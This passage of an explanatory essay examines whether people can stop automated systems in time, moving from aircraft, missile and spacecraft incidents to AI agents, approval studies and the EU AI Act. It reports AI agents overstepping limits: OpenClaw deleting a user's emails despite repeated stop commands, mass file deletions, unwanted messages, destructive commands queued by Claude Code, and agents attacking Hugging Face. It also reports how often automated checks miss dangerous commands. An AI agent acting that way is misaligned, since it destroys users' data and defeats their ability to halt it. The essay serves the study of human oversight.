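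The exception resembles the one US nuclear regulators made after Three Mile Island, but NASA has the opposite default, which is to let people override the automation. The difference is reasonable because a reactor's emergency injection has one well-understood purpose, while a spacecraft may be far from help and in a situation its designers never considered.

The exception is hard to apply to some actions. If a rocket is about to explode, its abort system may have to pull the crew away before they can understand the alarm. Overriding a necessary abort would be fatal, but an unnecessary abort is also dangerous. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which overrides fall under the exception.

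An override on board would have suited Nauka much better. Its thrusters had no useful work to do once the module had docked. In the sum for deciding whether to allow interruption, S was small because switching them off by mistake would have done little immediate harm, and M was large because leaving them on turned the whole station.

### Time, information and access

The incidents are easier to compare if time, information and access are kept separate.

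| Incident | Time available | Information | Access to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe test car | 5.6 seconds from first detection | The woman was visible to someone watching the road, but the system gave almost no warning | Immediate, through the wheel and brake |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Wrong classification, no identification signal and no wider picture | The crew could decline to fire |
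| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Very little once the launchers were ready | A false missile track, and people did not expect the order to cause a launch | A stop was possible in principle, but standby had been the effective safeguard |
| Nauka | Many minutes, because the station turned slowly | Good enough to know what had to stop | No direct command until the next pass over Russia |

More time did not make up for poor information, and having enough of both did not make up for lacking a direct way to stop the system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had roughly ten times as long as the Tempe operator, but another minute with the same screen would probably have led to the same decision. Nauka's controllers had enough time and information but still had to counter the module's thrust with other thrusters.

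The remedies differ for the same reason. The people overseeing Nauka needed a way to command it, which a louder alarm would not have given them. The Tempe operator needed to be watching the road, or to have a car that braked without her. A bigger stop button would not have helped, because she already had a brake pedal under her foot. The Patriot crew needed a second source of information that did not depend on the system's own classification, such as a shared picture of the airspace that showed a British aircraft on its way home.

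## Does a stop button work for AI agents?

The person supervising an AI agent can lack time, information and access at once. An agent may delete hundreds of files in a second, take steps nobody could have listed in advance, and run on a computer in another room.

### How an agent produces a sequence

An agent of this kind combines a language model, which produces text, with a program that turns some of that text into actions. The program gives the model the user's goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file, send a message or pay for an order. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model writes the next request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished, writes a question for the user or is interrupted.

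Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, changes a line and runs the test again. It could not have planned to open that file before reading the message. The user therefore has no list of steps to check the agent's actions against, unlike a pilot, who can compare each switch movement with a printed checklist.

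*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a rule that chooses each action based on the user's goal, the user's constraints, what the agent can currently observe, and what it remembers from earlier steps. Any of these inputs can lead to an action the user didn't want. For instance, a window may change just after the agent has read it, or an attacker may have planted false instructions in a web page.

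The steps also vary greatly in how much they do. One click on a checkbox can confirm a purchase, and one typed command can delete a folder, so users would learn even less from a progress bar that counted an agent's steps than pilots learned from the one on the Delft checklist.

### Approving actions, plans or nothing

Most agents offer some version of three arrangements, which correspond loosely to levels in LOAT.

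| Arrangement | When the user can object | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every command, edit or message | D2 |
| Approval of a plan | Before the first action, and then by interrupting | D3 or D4 |
| Automatic execution with interruption | While the agent is working | D3 or D4 if the user sets the task; D5 or D6 if the agent starts by itself, for example on a schedule |

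Approving each action is management by consent, and automatic execution is management by exception. Approving a plan combines the two. If the user can correct the agent mid-task and let it continue, D3 or D5 fits better than D4 or D6.

A pilot at D4 approves ten known switch movements, but a user who approves an agent's plan also approves steps the agent hasn't worked out yet. The plan might include "remove unused files", and the agent decides later which files count as unused.

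The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of how capable it is. They can make a very capable agent wait for approval or let a weak one run unsupervised.

### An agent that ignored "stop"

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she tried it on her real inbox, which was much larger, in February 2026.

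A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Yue's emails reached that limit, so OpenClaw condensed the earlier text, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that compaction loses detail. Yue said OpenClaw had lost her instruction to wait, which in Chen and colleagues' terms means that it kept the goal but lost the constraint.

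The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue told it not to, then repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Ahmed (2026) quotes in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

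In a message afterwards, the agent mentioned hundreds of trashed or archived emails, though some people have reported that she lost her entire inbox. Email services often keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have recovered many of them.

Compaction explains why the agent didn't wait for approval, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. Those messages may have waited in a queue while a bulk command ran, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The published accounts rest on Yue's posts and screenshots, which don't settle the question. The agent later apologized and claimed to remember the instruction that, according to Yue, compaction had removed. That apology doesn't settle the question either, because a model writes such a reply from the text in its context, which by then included her complaint.

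Under either explanation, her stop command was one more message for the agent to process, with no separate path. A stop button on a screen that can freeze has the same weakness. Tom's Hardware adds that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is a built-in OpenClaw command. All the messages quoted in Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", contained other words. If the readers were right, Yue, like the Lufthansa crew, had a control that would have worked if she had known about it.

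After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a file that survives compaction. That is safer than leaving it in the chat, but the model still has to follow the rule. A program that blocks all deletions until the user clicks a button works regardless of what is in the model's context.

### How little time there may be

Yue had time to send several messages, but others may not. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer claims that a coding agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim is unverified, and the developer has since deleted the Reddit post containing it. If it is accurate, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. At that rate, an operator who needs five seconds to stop the agent would lose about 2,300 files after the first sign of trouble, and one who looks at the screen once a minute could lose about 28,000 between checks.

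Such speed suggests that the agent issued a few bulk commands rather than 48,000 separate ones. If so, the best time to object was before a one-line command ran, and the user would have had to understand what it would do.

To use a stop button, people also have to know that an agent is doing something wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it didn't identify its agents' part in the attack until days afterward.

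### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 12 files and the user stops it after seven. The program no longer runs, because seven files use the new name and five use the old one. Version-control software can restore the original versions, but only if somebody saved them there first.

Messages are harder to take back. Root.cz reports that a software engineer, Chris Boyd, connected OpenClaw to his phone's messages and it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other contacts. Stopping it after 100 would have prevented the rest, but the recipients would still have received the first 100. A purchase falls in between, since the shop might agree to cancel it.

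An agent can also start other agents, background programs and scheduled jobs, which may keep running after the user stops the agent on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss at the company. Its coding agent, Claude Code, tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands first. If it had not, a person who stopped the agent a minute later might still have had to find and empty the queue.

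Withdrawing the agent's access to accounts and machines is a more dependable stop, because it also blocks any helpers that use the same access. But like cutting the power to a robot arm, it can leave a job half done. An agent that is moving data between two servers, for example, can then neither finish the move nor put the data back.

However a user stops an agent, they need a record of what it has already done. Its changes may be spread over a dozen files and three online accounts, which are harder to check than the ten switches a pilot can look at after interrupting a checklist.

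### What experienced users do

The best data on how people supervise agents at work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could approve everything in advance. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

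Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for when they are needed. If so, users moved from management by consent to management by exception on their own.

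The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. New users who dislike an action can refuse it at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore come from users interrupting actions they would once have refused at the prompt, as Anthropic acknowledges. Longer turns would also raise the rate, even if users watched no more closely. Someone who interrupts once every ten minutes of work interrupts 5% of 30-second turns but 10% of one-minute turns.

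The reasons for interrupting were also mixed. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which comes closest to catching a mistake. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude sorted these reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations because of its privacy rules.

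Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so a user can easily watch them. But by January 2026, the longest one in 1,000 turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests that those who try will not do it well.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions act as hold points that nobody had to set in advance. They help only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that the model may ask at the wrong moments. Yue's agent announced its plan and went ahead without waiting for an answer.

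The data can't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't. This is h in the calculation for deciding whether to allow interruption, and estimating it requires an experiment in which the agent is known to be wrong.

### Whether approval catches mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5, an early language model, wrote plans for everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm or booking a flight, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed.

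Some participants could edit the plan before the agent began. Some could check each action and then approve it, comment on it or replace it. Others could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly in three of the six cases, and on average.

| Task | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, with a flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
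| Alarm, with a correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan, with a correct plan that the agent often carried out wrongly | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people helped when they stepped in at the stage where the fault was. Editing improved the flawed currency plan, and checking the agent's actions helped when it chose an unsuitable itinerary. But people who edited the correct alarm plan often made it worse. On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and participants who were involved reported a heavier mental load.

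The trip to Japan is the most discouraging case. Participants approved or changed every action, yet more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong. To catch the error, they had to compare the proposed itinerary with a long list of requirements.

Plausible plans also misled people. The currency plan never produced a correct result without editing, but more than 80% of the participants who couldn't edit it said they trusted it. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the flawed plan for a credit card payment still worked in 78% of fully automatic runs.

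Newer agents make fewer errors than one built on GPT-3.5, so the success rates are out of date. People may not have become better at spotting the remaining errors, particularly if these are subtler. The participants were also handling imaginary money, and people may read more carefully when the money is their own.

Nobody in the experiment could let the agent run and interrupt it. Nor could anyone in *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project in which 160 people registered for exams online. In the most automated version, the system filled in the whole registration and the user could accept it, reject it or ask for another. People finished sooner and made fewer errors with either of the two automated versions than by hand. They also intervened less often, but the study counted every edit to a field as an intervention, even when people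 were doing the whole job by hand. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone supervised the system.

### When prompts become routine

Another problem with frequent approval requests is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of prompts about a single action. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading.

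Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring both the check and a person's approval would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone.

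Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agent run longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from Olson and Sarter's pilots.

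Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

By mid-2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Where no human answers the prompts anyway, the realistic comparison is between an automated check and no check.

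### Asking only about what matters

People's attention is better used on the few actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent takes 500 actions in a day and the user spends ten seconds on each approval, approving everything takes 83 minutes. Approving only the four irreversible actions takes 40 seconds, so the user would have time to spend several minutes on each.

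Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. A user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. But a plan is easier to judge than a line of code because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

It is hard to decide which actions are consequential. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but the same command aimed at a public site could leak it. Auto mode therefore checks the destination before an upload runs, and looks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. It still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety research company, it missed 12% of disguised attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

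Some actions are better not left to the agent. Auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user has to do that by hand or change modes. The Delft checklist treats irreversible switches the same way. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a mistake can affect, although each new task may need new settings.

Rare prompts also have a drawback, because a user who has heard nothing from an agent for two hours may not know what it has been doing when it asks a question. The prompt should therefore explain the situation as well as name the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its study didn't test whether people review better when they have fewer prompts to answer.

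### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt some AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or can halt them in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and the design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on that output.

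These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Whether an agent falls under Article 14 depends largely on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a private inbox probably would not, so the law might not have helped Yue.

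According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. This leaves room for stricter approval of actions with more serious consequences. The article does not specify how much time an overseer must have to intervene, or how a provider should show that real people can stop the system in time.

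The requirement for a safe state may be the hardest to apply to agents. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly decides to reject 400 applicants, and an overseer stops it after it has sent 250 rejection emails. The agent will do no further harm, but 250 people believe they have been rejected. The employer can reverse those decisions only if it has a record of who received an email, and some applicants may have accepted other offers by the time it contacts them.
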